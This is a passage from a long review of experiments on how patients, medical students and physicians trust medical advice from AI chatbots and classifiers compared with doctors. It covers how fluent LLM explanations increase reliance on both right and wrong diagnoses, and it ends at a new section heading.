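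In Shekar's third experiment, the effects of the text and the label roughly cancelled out. With correct labels, the high-accuracy AI answers scored 4.10 for trust and the doctors' answers 4.15. In the experiment by Ruben and colleagues, the text had a larger effect than the label, and the AI's replies still scored 0.46 points higher when both were correctly labelled. The label had a similar effect in both studies, but the gap between the texts was about twice as large in Ruben's.

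### What a reader sees

Ruben and colleagues also had research assistants score each reply from 1 to 3 on 13 features without knowing who wrote it. The physicians' replies seemed far more hurried (2.42 against 1.11). ChatGPT's were more structured (2.04 against 1.29) and encouraged follow-up more (2.71 against 1.61). They also contained more reassurance and more medical information, but no more jargon.

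*Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots* reports that chatbots often listed possible explanations from most to least likely, while doctors often replied first with a series of questions. To someone rating a single reply, the list looks thorough and the questions don't look like an answer, even though a doctor may need the information to give safe advice.

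Ruben and colleagues reproduce a question from a 28-year-old whose cardiologist suspects a narrowed aorta, and who has read that people who go untreated in infancy live to 35 on average. The doctor replies that the figure comes from people who never get treatment, and names the tests that would confirm the diagnosis. The reply is also blunt, promising that the patient "will not drop dead suddenly". ChatGPT's well-organised reply opens with sympathy, explains the condition, describes surgery and suggests a mental health professional for the anxiety, but it never mentions the figure that frightened the patient. A lay reader can easily tell which reply is gentler, but has to go back to the question to notice that omission.

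### Whether length explains the preference

A liking for longer answers probably doesn't explain why people in Shekar's study preferred the high-accuracy AI answers to the doctors'. The doctors' answers averaged 47 words, the high-accuracy AI answers 44, and the low-accuracy AI answers 40. The answers did not differ significantly on a standard readability formula, yet participants said they understood both kinds of AI answer better than the doctors', some of which had spelling mistakes and muddled sentences. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) also kept lengths similar in *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information*, and they found a preference for AI text both in their survey and when they repeated it in a laboratory with 40 people.

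The gap in length is much larger with a newer model. *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.1, which could draw on guidelines and patient-education material, with six senior UK diabetes specialists in answering questions about glucose sensor readings. The model's answers averaged 211 words, while the specialists' averaged 73, though the researchers had suggested that the specialists write 150 to 250.

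The same specialists then rated the model's answers and one another's without being told the source. They gave the model 4.37 out of 5 and their colleagues 3.58. Word count did not explain the gap, and among the specialists' answers, longer ones scored slightly lower on empathy. The model's lead was about twice as large for empathy (1.06 points) as for accuracy (0.56), perhaps partly because the researchers had instructed the model to be empathetic. Raters flagged major safety concerns in 3 of 432 ratings for the model and 3 of 432 for the specialists.

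However, the blinding didn't work well. Raters correctly identified the source 81% of the time, so their opinions of AI may have influenced their scores. Agreement between single ratings was also much lower for accuracy (0.09) than for empathy (0.32), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. This is partly because most answers were fairly accurate, so there was little difference between them for raters to agree on.

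Raters sometimes prefer the shorter answer. Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, tested ChatGPT 3.5 on 70 real questions sent to a drug information service in Hannover, mostly by hospital doctors. A team there drafts each reply and a senior physician approves it. The service's replies were typically 77 words long and ChatGPT's 186. All three physicians who rated them preferred the service's replies and found factual errors more often in ChatGPT's. One of the three saw no significant difference in language quality but still rated the service's information higher. These raters, too, nearly always recognised ChatGPT's answers, so bias may have added to the gap.

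### When lay readers notice a mistake

The Hannover raters could check the answers against their medical training. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people, mostly in Germany, the UK and Switzerland, to judge 15 chatbot answers about five common problems. Ten answers were right and five were wrong. On average, about 75% of participants agreed that a right answer was accurate, and 23% agreed that a wrong one was. This gap of about 50 points is far larger than the 8-point gap in Shekar's study.

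The kind of mistake probably explains much of the difference. Only 11% accepted an answer that said heartburn is never dangerous and told the user to ignore it, while 36% accepted one that attributed a headache with disturbed vision to eye strain or dehydration. Many people know that persistent heartburn can need medical attention, but fewer know which headaches are warning signs.

Shekar's participants had less information to judge by. For instance, one patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. GPT-3 said the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. Both answers sound reasonable to someone who has never heard of the condition.

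Denecke and Gabarron's study is only a rough guide to how well people detect errors. The researchers judged the answers' accuracy themselves, with no clinician checking them, and everyone saw the answers in the same order. Readers also rejected good advice, with 30% disagreeing that one correct answer, about a child with a high fever, was accurate.

Two very small studies compared lay and expert judgments. Ruben and colleagues cite one in which 17 rheumatology patients rated chatbot and physician answers about the same, while four rheumatologists rated the chatbot's lower. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), which included ten lay people and five physicians, lay people trusted Gemini's answers more when the answers were more medically accurate. They found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians found those answers more accurate and complete. Both studies are too small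 to settle how closely lay trust follows accuracy.

### From ratings to real decisions

Nobody in these experiments acted on the advice, so the ratings show only what people found believable.

The doctors' answers also don't represent ordinary medical care well. Ruben and colleagues warn that the doctors were replying anonymously to strangers on a forum and had no responsibility for them as patients. In a consultation, the doctor could have asked questions, examined the patient and corrected misunderstandings. The result is therefore better evidence about written messages than about whether people would prefer a chatbot to an appointment.

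Preferring the AI's answer isn't necessarily a mistake either. In *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery*, a study of questions about weight-loss surgery, 17% of experts' answers were incorrect, compared with 5% of chatbots'. In *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (2026), physicians who didn't know the source rated answers from all four AI set-ups above other physicians' answers for accuracy and completeness. People who choose a more accurate AI for its manner still get the better advice. But *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, found that doctors matched or beat the AI on some specialised questions, and readers who judge answers by their manner wouldn't notice when this happened.

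Better models reduce the harm from overreliance even if readers get no better at spotting poor answers. Suppose people accept 87% of poor answers, as Shekar's participants did. If 44 of every 100 answers are poor, the rate physicians found for GPT-3, people accept about 38 poor answers. If only 2 of every 100 are poor, they accept fewer than 2. Overreliance then does harm about one-twentieth as often, but someone who receives a poor answer is just as likely to believe it.

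Shekar and colleagues expect their findings to hold for newer models because those still make mistakes. That is plausible for questions readers know nothing about, but the 87% figure may not apply to newer models. GPT-3 wrote about 40 words per answer and GPT-5.1 about 210 in Guo's study. Longer answers give readers more claims to check, but also surround any wrong claim with more correct material.

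## Plain-language explanations of a skin diagnosis

Chatbots usually give reasons with their answers. Participants in Shekar's experiments read both together, so those experiments can't show how much the reasons persuaded anyone. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by keeping an AI's diagnosis the same and changing the explanation. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026.

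### Four ways to explain a diagnosis

In the first of two studies, 623 people without medical training each judged whether 12 photographs of skin showed a harmless mole or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Beforehand, they worked through a short tutorial on the ABCDE rule, a checklist for melanoma that includes asymmetry, irregular borders and multiple colours.

An image classifier that the researchers had trained gave a diagnosis for each photograph. They chose the images so that it was right on 10 and wrong on 2 for every participant. That is 83.3%, close to its accuracy in testing. Participants saw its diagnoses in one of four forms:

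- a bare prediction, with a confidence score
- a heat map of the parts of the image that had contributed most to the prediction
- three similar photographs with the same diagnosis
- a few bullet points of plain-language reasons, written by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images

The researchers sent GPT-4V the photograph and the diagnosis the classifier had made, right or wrong, and asked it to explain that diagnosis to a lay person. The prompt told it to be brief, list only criteria it was certain of and add nothing else, which left no room for doubt or disagreement. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the explanations sound more confident.

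The study also varied when participants saw the AI's output. Some decided before seeing it and again afterward. Others saw the output alongside the photograph, then reconsidered with the output hidden. The main results come from the first group, since only they gave an opinion before seeing the output.

### What happened to the public's accuracy

People were right 69.7% of the time without help and, averaged over the four forms, 75.8% of the time with the AI. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for each form.

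| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prediction | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| LLM explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The LLM explanations helped the most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. The gap between the two effects was 34.5 points, compared with 23.2 for the bare prediction, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But neither the extra gain (4.8 points) nor the extra loss (6.5) is statistically significant on its own, and the four forms did not differ significantly in overall accuracy. If the groups were equal in size, only about 78 people decided first and then read an LLM explanation, and each of them saw two wrong diagnoses. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that the explanations made people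 follow the AI more, but much weaker evidence of how much more.

Almost all of the improvement came from harmless moles. Across the four forms, accuracy rose by 11.1 points on moles and by 0.5 points on melanomas, and the melanoma gain could be chance. The AI mostly reduced false alarms. Average accuracy doesn't show this because it counts a false alarm and a missed melanoma as equally bad.

People who correctly identify a skin condition may still not know what to do about it. *An AI-powered dermatology program led to more confident, accurate diagnoses* (Lutton, 2026) describes a randomised study in which people identified skin conditions correctly 22.8% of the time with an AI tool and 7.9% with a web search. The tool did not improve their understanding of the next steps for care.

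Three dermatologists rated the explanations in Xu's study for correctness and informativeness. In the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports that non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. The preprint's figures support only the narrower claim that weak explanations could persuade people, not that people preferred them to good ones. When the AI was right, poorly rated LLM explanations raised accuracy roughly 9 to 12 points more than poorly rated heat maps or similar photographs did. When the AI was wrong, well-rated LLM explanations lowered accuracy about 12 points more than well-rated heat maps did.

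### How accurate the AI has to be

Whether the explanations help on average depends on how often the AI is right. If it is right a share *p* of the time, the average change in accuracy with an LLM explanation, compared with no AI at all, is

*p* × 13.4 − (1 − *p*) × 21.1

At 83.3% accuracy, the gain is 11.2 points and the loss is 3.5, for a net gain of about 7.7. The gain and loss are equal when accuracy is *p* = 21.1 / (13.4 + 21.1), or about 61%. At lower accuracy, people would do better on their own.

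The LLM explanation adds 4.8 points more than the bare prediction when the AI is right and subtracts 6.5 more when it is wrong. The explanation is therefore better on average when *p*, the probability that the AI is right, exceeds 6.5 / (4.8 + 6.5), or about 58%.

| AI's accuracy | Average change with a bare prediction | Average change with an LLM explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −3.0 | −3.9 |
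| 60% | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| 75% | +2.8 | +4.8 |
| 83.3% | +4.7 | +7.7 |
| 95% | +7.4 | +11.7 |

Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist at MIT and one of the study's leaders, similarly told Zewe that non-experts did better because they relied more on the model, and that this helped because the team had trained a very good one.

These calculations assume that people defer to the AI equally however accurate it is, which is unlikely to be exactly true. People who repeatedly see an AI make mistakes will probably follow it less, as Dietvorst's participants did, which would reduce the losses at the bottom of the table. People may defer more to a very accurate AI, so each of its rare errors would mislead more of them. But those errors may also fall on harder images, where people would have been wrong anyway, so they would lower people's accuracy less. The 58% figure is especially rough because it depends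 on the two differences that weren't significant.

### Fewer errors caught

A higher average can go along with a worse ability to spot the AI's mistakes. Suppose that people get 70% of images right on their own, whether or not the AI would have been right about them. (That is close to the overall figure, but the true rates for the two kinds of image may differ.) Give them 120 images, with an AI that is right on 100 and wrong on 20, and apply the changes that Xu and colleagues measured:

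| | Correct decisions, out of 120 | AI errors caught, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84 | 14 |
| Bare prediction | 90 | 11 |
| LLM explanation | 93 | 10 |

The LLM explanation gives the highest total accuracy but the worst results when the AI is wrong. A developer who measured only total accuracy would prefer it. Whether that is the right choice depends on the type of error, because four more missed melanomas would matter far more than 13 fewer mistakes about harmless moles.

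LLM explanations raised people's agreement with right diagnoses by 13.4 points and with wrong ones by 21.1. This narrowed the gap between the two, which is a sign of worse judgment.

Under the same 70% assumption, the LLM explanations would have been more persuasive when they were right. Of the people who started out disagreeing with the diagnosis, a net 45% would have switched to a right one after reading an LLM explanation and 30% to a wrong one. For the bare prediction, the figures would be 29% and 21%. But far more people could change their minds for the worse, because 70% start out disagreeing with a wrong diagnosis and only 30% with a right one. This suggests that people kept some ability to resist bad reasons, but not enough to offset how much more they followed the AI overall.

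### Why fluent reasons persuade

Xu and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to fluency, which is how coherent and easy to read a text is, whether or not it is true. People have to interpret an abstract heat map or carefully compare similar photographs, but a few clear sentences take little effort to read and connect what the reader can see to a conclusion. People can mistake that ease for understanding, and a diagnosis they feel they understand seems to them more likely to be right.

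The reasons can also change what people see. In one case the classifier labelled an unusual but harmless mole a melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation included the line "The shape of one half does not match the other half." Most moles are a little uneven, so someone who has just read that this one is asymmetrical will look for asymmetry and probably find it. Xu and colleagues found that the explanations rarely contained invented features and more often cited melanoma criteria that the image met only partly or unclearly.

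Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Between Knowledge and Care*, use the term "fluency illusion" for the way polished AI answers can seem more authoritative than their medical content warrants. They based the idea on accounts from 21 people with type 2 diabetes and on ratings and interviews from seven endocrinologists, so their study describes the pattern but doesn't measure its effect on decisions.

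Xu's experiment doesn't isolate the effect of fluency either. The LLM explanations differed from the heat maps in content as well as style, and they applied the checklist participants had just learned in the tutorial. People may have found the explanations convincing because the LLM seemed to do the task correctly. A direct test would present the same reasons in both clumsy and polished prose.

Lay readers have some reason to be persuaded by a good explanation. When it comes from a person, it is often a sign that they know the subject, because people who are guessing tend to hesitate, hedge or get muddled. But an explanation is evidence for a diagnosis only if it would be harder to produce for a wrong one, and GPT-4V would write a tidy justification for whichever diagnosis it received.

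Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a convincing explanation should change a person's confidence in a diagnosis. The classifier is right on 10 images out of 12, so before reading any explanation a person should put the chance that it is right at 83%. The 90% and 40% figures that follow are invented for illustration. Suppose a lay reader finds 90% of the explanations convincing, whether the diagnosis is right or wrong. A convincing explanation is then not evidence that the diagnosis is right, and the chance stays at 83%. Suppose an expert, who can check the reasons against the image, finds 90% convincing when the diagnosis is right but only 40% when it is wrong. For the expert, a convincing explanation raises the chance to 92%, and an unconvincing one lowers it to 45%. The lay reader's mistake is to update as the expert does despite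 being unable to check the reasons against the image.

Xu draws the same distinction in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a news release from Columbia's biomedical informatics department. Experts can test an explanation against what they already know, while someone less experienced may treat it as part of the evidence.

### Physicians and medical students

The second study gave 153 primary care physicians a much harder task. They looked at 12 photographs of skin conditions and typed in up to three possible diagnoses for each, in order of likelihood. The AI was correct about 79% of the time.

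The physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without the AI, and 21.5 percentage points more often with it. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy changed by no more than about 2 points with any form of explanation, and none of the changes was significant. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians are resilient to the AI's errors.

The evidence for that is weaker than it looks. A group that is right 11.5% of the time has at most 11.5 points to lose. A physician who replaced a wrong diagnosis of their own with a different wrong one from the AI would also appear unaffected. And the physicians didn't follow the AI very closely when it was right. One who simply copied its diagnosis into the first box every time would have scored about 79%, while the physicians ended up at around 33%. Some of their resistance to bad advice may have been a general reluctance to put the AI's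 answer first, which in this experiment was underreliance. (The regression tables for physicians also include an age group of under 18, so at least one of these "physicians" either ticked the wrong box or was not a physician.)

Zewe reports that clinicians did best with the AI's prediction alone. It raised the accuracy of their first diagnosis the most, by 25.8 points compared with 17.7 for the LLM explanation, but the difference could be due to chance. The heat map raised accuracy the most when the researchers counted a case as correct if any of the three diagnoses was right. The one clear advantage of LLM explanations for physicians was better calibration. The correlation between a physician's confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with the explanations and 0.08 without any AI.

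Since the public and the physicians did different tasks, Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. Participants were counted as deferential if they were right only on cases where the AI was right. After adjustment for other differences, physicians were 6.7 points less likely than students to be deferential, and people who knew more about skin disease were 7.3 points less likely than those who knew less. This fits the idea that expertise protects people, but people can also meet this definition because they don't know the diagnosis. Someone with the physicians' average unaided accuracy who ignored the AI would miss two cases in a row about 78% of the time, and could be counted as deferential.

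Other studies of doctors have had mixed results. Dermatologists in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* were 2.8 points more accurate when the AI's prediction came with an explanation than when it didn't. But in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians resisted wrong advice 92% of the time when they saw no support for it in the cited sources, and only 35% of the time when they saw support.

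### Deciding before seeing the AI

People who decide on a diagnosis before seeing the AI's find out whether the two differ, and a difference is a reason to look again. If they see the AI's diagnosis first, they may never learn that they would have chosen a different one. They may also anchor on it, which means starting from the AI's answer and adjusting too little.

Xu and colleagues report that when the AI was wrong, seeing it first led to worse outcomes for both the public and physicians. Among the public, the share of people who deferred to the AI was 8.4 points higher on average when the AI came first. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19.0 points, for those who read LLM explanations. Columbia DBMI presents this as a weak point in the physicians' resistance.

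Both results are uncertain. The increase among the public was not statistically significant. The 153 physicians were split into eight groups of about 19, so a 19-point difference amounts to roughly four people. Final accuracy over all the cases hardly depended on the order, with a difference of 0.5 points for the public and 2.0 for physicians, both well within what chance could produce.

Even so, forming an opinion before seeing the AI's takes little effort, and Xu and colleagues recommend it for clinicians. Schaffernak's participants also preferred that a doctor do this when they imagined being the patient of one who used AI. Zewe describes a variant in which the user gives a diagnosis and the AI then suggests other conditions to consider.

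In judge-advisor experiments, participants always give their own estimate before seeing advice, but someone who sends a chatbot a photo of a mole may not have formed any view of it. If seeing the AI's answer first increases deference, these experiments understate how much people defer to chatbots at home.

### Choosing drugs in Wuhan

A laboratory experiment in Wuhan, China, found a similar pattern with text instead of images (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*). The participants were 257 medical students in their fourth to sixth years, though the paper often calls them physicians. Each student read 15 cases from a bank of Chinese medical exam questions and chose between five drugs. GPT-4o answered 73.4% of all the questions in the bank correctly, compared with 61.7% for the students on a separate set from the same bank.

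Students divided 100 percentage points among the five drugs, saw the AI's advice, and divided the points again. The researchers paid them more for giving more points to the right drug. Half of the students saw only a recommendation, and half also read GPT-4o's reasons. Within each half, some saw a single recommended drug and others saw the AI's top two with probabilities, such as 70% for one and 30% for the other. The researchers told everyone in the instructions that the AI was right more than 70% of the time.

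| Average probability given to the right drug, after advice | No explanation | Explanation | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 |
| AI wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 |

At GPT-4o's accuracy, explanations added 3.3 points on average compared with unexplained advice. The break-even accuracy, at which explanations would neither help nor hurt on average, was about 44%. It was lower than the 58% in Xu's lay study partly because the students already followed unexplained advice so closely that an explanation could do little further harm.

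Explanations had large effects on some students that the averages don't show. When a student started with the wrong drug and the AI was right, an explanation raised the final probability the student gave the right drug from 74.6% to 88.4%. When the student started with the right drug and the AI was wrong, an explanation lowered that probability from 35.7% to 21.3%. Explanations also raised students' confidence when the AI was wrong, from 0.84 to 0.89 on a scale from 0.2 (equal weight on all five drugs) to 1 (all the weight on one).

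With explanations, students gave the AI more weight both when it was right and when it was wrong, and the gap between the two barely changed. Khanna and colleagues estimated this weight by working out how accurate a student must have assumed the AI to be, given where the student started and how far they moved. Without explanations, students moved as if the AI were 83.9% accurate when it was right and 75.8% when it was wrong. With explanations, the figures were 88.2% and 79.2%. Khanna and colleagues also argue that explanations made students worse at telling right advice from wrong, because explanations increased the change in their answers more when the AI was wrong. But that comparison doesn't allow for the fact that students start further from the AI's answer when it is wrong, so they have further to move.

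The paper also reports that showing probabilities made the explanations more harmful. When the AI was wrong, an explanation lowered the weight students gave the right drug by 6.6 percentage points if the advice came with probabilities and by 3.1 if it named a single drug. The standard errors are large enough that this difference could be due to chance. Students who saw probabilities and an explanation still gave the right drug more weight (11.6%) than students who saw a single recommendation with an explanation (7.3%) or without one (10.4%).

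Khanna and colleagues propose giving explanations only when the AI is confident. This would help if the AI's confidence tracked its accuracy, but it hardly did in their data. GPT-4o was right on 74.4% of the cases that passed their confidence threshold, one percentage point higher than its accuracy on all cases.

### Reasons that a reader can check

Recent experiments on other tasks mostly support Zhou's conclusion that explanations increase reliance without improving judgment. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of people who followed right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but the share who overrode wrong advice stayed about the same (40.0% without explanations, 37.7% with them). *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones and did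 not improve average accuracy.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found an exception using questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. LLM explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI's right answers (from 62.5% to 89.2%) and to recover from its wrong ones (from 27.5% to 47.5%).

The likely reason is that LSAT questions test reasoning about a short passage that contains everything a reader needs, so a reader can spot a bad argument for a wrong answer. With a skin diagnosis, a lay person can look at a mole and confirm that its border is irregular, as the explanation says, but has no way of knowing how many harmless moles have irregular borders too.

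## Doctors taking advice from an AI or from a colleague

The physicians in Xu's experiment seemed to resist wrong diagnoses from an AI, but the task was so hard that their accuracy had little room to fall. They saw no advice from people, so we can't tell whether they would have treated a colleague's suggestion differently. Doctors routinely ask each other for advice and know enough medicine to judge an answer by its content, so they should be better able than most people to ignore who gave it.

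### Chest X-rays with an AI's or a radiologist's name on the advice

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. These physicians often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them than radiologists do. Each participant saw eight cases, each with an X-ray, a short patient history and a suggested diagnosis, which was accurate in six cases and inaccurate in two. Human experts had produced all the advice, but some participants were told it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

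Radiologists rated advice 0.53 points lower when it carried the AI label, about half the 1.00 points they took off for inaccurate advice. The other physicians took off 0.22 points for the AI label, which could be chance, and only 0.40 for inaccuracy. Gaube and colleagues conclude that only the experts (the radiologists) showed algorithm aversion. But the difference between 0.53 and 0.22 could also be chance, so the evidence that radiologists marked the AI down is stronger than the evidence that they did so more than other doctors. The evidence that radiologists were better at spotting bad advice is firmer. As with lay readers, the label didn't detectably change how well either group told good advice from bad.

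The label had no detectable effect on the diagnoses either, but the accuracy of the advice had a very large one:

| | Radiologists | Internal and emergency medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses with accurate advice | 90% | 75% |
| Correct diagnoses with inaccurate advice | 50% | 38% |
| Physicians who were wrong on both inaccurate cases | 28% | 42% |
| Physicians who were right on both inaccurate cases | 28% | 17% |

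(The top two rows are worked out from the bottom two and from the gaps that Gaube and colleagues report, of 40.1 and 37.5 points.)

Expertise helped a good deal, but half of the radiologists' diagnoses were still wrong when the advice was wrong. Wrong advice did some of its worst damage when the abnormality was behind the heart or at the top of a lung. Radiologists know that people often miss abnormalities there, and a doctor who accepts a plausible diagnosis has less reason to check those areas.

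Everyone in the experiment received advice, so the 40-point gap combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. *When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes an experiment that also measured unaided accuracy and found a smaller drop. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 US clinicians to assess cases of acute respiratory failure, and systematically biased AI predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points from the unaided baseline.

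Bihorac also describes a trial in Lahore by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. Those who could consult an AI with errors planted in half of the cases averaged 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those whose AI was accurate throughout. One of the planted errors supported a wrong diagnosis with results from a nerve and muscle test that the physicians had never been given, so they could have caught it without knowing much neurology. Because everyone took the course, the trial can't show whether the gap would have been wider without it.

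Gaube and colleagues also argue that some physicians are consistently susceptible to bad advice, because more than a quarter of radiologists and over 40% of the other physicians were "always" wrong when the advice was inaccurate. But each physician saw only two such cases. If every radiologist had had a 50% chance of being wrong on each, 25% would have been wrong on both and 25% right on both, close to the actual results. The same calculation for the other physicians gives 39% wrong on both and 14% right on both. Some doctors may be consistently susceptible, but two cases each are far too few to identify them, and none of the traits the researchers measured predicted who was misled.

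### General practitioners and a cancer calculator

Gaube's experiment can't show how far anyone's opinion moved, because a diagnosis is either right or wrong. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, measured this with the judge-advisor design. UK general practitioners (GPs) read descriptions of hypothetical patients with possible symptoms of bowel cancer and estimated each patient's risk. They then saw the figure from QCancer, a validated risk calculator available in GPs' own software, and could revise their estimate.

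On average the GPs gave their own estimates and the calculator's equal weight, which is a weight on advice of about 0.5. That is higher than was typical in the earlier experiments Pálfi and colleagues list, where the weight was mostly between 0.2 and 0.3 for other people's advice and between 0.35 and 0.45 for an algorithm's. The national security professionals whom Logg tested gave algorithms only 0.15 to 0.30, so expertise alone evidently doesn't determine the weight. The GPs may have given the advice more weight because it was real advice on a task they do at work, whereas some of Logg's tasks had nothing to do with the professionals' field.

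Pálfi and colleagues describe their result as optimistic, but the weight of 0.5 that the GPs gave QCancer was probably well below the best one. A weight of 0.5 is best when adviser and judge are equally accurate and make independent errors. QCancer is based on the records of millions of patients, and the researchers limited the case descriptions to factors that it takes into account, so the GPs had almost no information that the calculator lacked. In a real consultation a GP also sees the patient, notices that he looks grey and remembers that he never complains, so giving the calculator less than full weight makes more sense there.

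The experiment also tested what happens when the advice is a long way from the doctor's own view. Earlier research had found that people give distant advice less weight, and there are two accounts of why:

- People reject opinions that are extreme by their own standards. They should then move fewer points towards very distant advice than towards moderately distant advice.
- People respond to the size of the gap, but less and less as it grows. They should then always move more points for a wider gap, even if they cover a smaller fraction of it.

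The advice did not influence the GPs substantially less when it conflicted with their own estimates, which fits the second account better. By contrast, Pálfi and colleagues cite an interview study in which 15 GPs used a cancer risk algorithm while seeing actors who played patients. The experienced GPs claimed to ignore the algorithm when its result differed from their own judgement. They were different doctors in a different setting, so some of them may have done so, but the study did not measure this.

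There was no human adviser in Pálfi's experiment, so it can't show whether the GPs would have moved as far for a cancer specialist.

### Asking about something outside one's own field

A randomised study from October 2026 compared AI and human advice in consultations, in which a doctor asks a specialist how to manage a patient. According to *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated advice as highly as a human specialist's. They also adopted recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they believed the advice came from an AI or a specialist.

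The ratings seem to differ from those of Gaube's radiologists, and attitudes to AI may well have softened in five years. But the internal and emergency physicians in Gaube's study didn't clearly rate the AI lower either. Radiologists were judging advice about their everyday work, while a doctor who asks for a consultation has already decided that somebody else knows more. It would make sense for the source to matter less in a consultation, although no experiment here has tested the same doctors in both situations. Equal adoption also doesn't show good judgment, because doctors could be adopting bad recommendations from both sources equally often.

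Two other recent experiments fit the idea that doctors rely on advice more when they know less. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), primary care physicians wrote a plan for a patient, read an AI's recommendation and could then revise the plan. They left it unchanged in 22.1% of ordinary primary care cases and 7.5% of specialist ones. The share of specialist plans that followed guidelines rose from 30.2% to 60.4%. Across all the cases, 25.5% of plans moved up a quality grade and 3.0% moved down. Revising more often in specialist cases is roughly consistent with the weighting formula, under which someone whose own errors are large should move further towards a good adviser.

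*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* compared doctors at different levels within one specialty. When their first diagnosis differed from the AI's, otology professors switched to the AI's in 65.8% of cases, senior residents in 84.0% and junior residents in 79.7%. The professors rejected the AI's diagnosis in only 26 cases, and their final diagnosis was right in 11 of them. Across all three groups, doctors who switched were right 95.9% of the time. The AI was usually right when it disagreed with a doctor, so rejecting its diagnosis was often underreliance, though it would have looked like good judgment if the AI had been less accurate.

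Doctors can also choose not to consult the AI. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) used cases from real electronic consultations and randomised which resources 101 US attending physicians could use. The physicians did better with access to GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources, but some with access never used it. Performance differed more between users and non-users than between the assigned groups. The comparison between users and non-users is weaker evidence for the AI, because physicians who chose to use it may have differed in other ways.

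### When the patients contradict the AI

Doctors in these experiments rarely found out whether the advice had been right. In practice, they see some of their patients again, so over time they should be able to recognize a bad adviser. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether they do. Its participants, recruited online, said they worked as doctors and reported more than ten years' experience on average.

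Each doctor treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the doctor saw the classification, decided whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The classification was meaningless because the drug had the same effect in both groups. In the first experiment (105 doctors), 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second (118 doctors), 70% recovered either way, so the drug did nothing. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

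| | "High sensitivity" patients | "Low sensitivity" patients |
|---|---|---|
| Working drug: share treated | 89% | 56% |
| Working drug: rated effectiveness (correct answer 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness (correct answer 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

With the working drug, the doctors' choices imply that about 65% of the "high sensitivity" patients recovered and 48% of the others, or five fewer people out of 30. This gap arose because the doctors gave the drug more often to patients the AI had labeled "high sensitivity". A doctor who compared overall recoveries in the two groups would have thought the AI's label was right. Only a doctor who compared the treated patients in each group would have seen that it was meaningless.

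Following the label also kept doctors from seeing evidence against it. A doctor who treats 89% of the "high sensitivity" patients leaves about three untreated, which is too few to learn what happens without the drug. But doctors did have enough untreated patients to compare among the "low sensitivity" patients in the second experiment. The average doctor treated 11 of them and left 19 untreated, and about 70% of each group recovered, yet doctors still rated the useless drug at 47.

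Vinas and colleagues describe the result as an illusion of causality, but it may partly reflect how doctors understood the question. Ratings for "high sensitivity" patients were close to 70 in both experiments, as they would be if doctors took "effective" to mean how often treated patients got better. But this can't explain the gap of about 20 points between the two groups, because treated patients recovered equally often in both. The gap is therefore clearer evidence that the AI's label shaped what doctors believed.

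This pattern may have little to do with the label coming from an AI. The same researchers had earlier found it among members of the public, in a version of the task that did not present the classification as an AI's. Doctors also learn to work within established classifications and to challenge them only with a strong reason, which is usually sensible. The doctors in the study had no other information about the patients and no hint that the system was experimental. A doctor with a patient's full history would have more information to weigh against a label.

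### Slower answers to an AI

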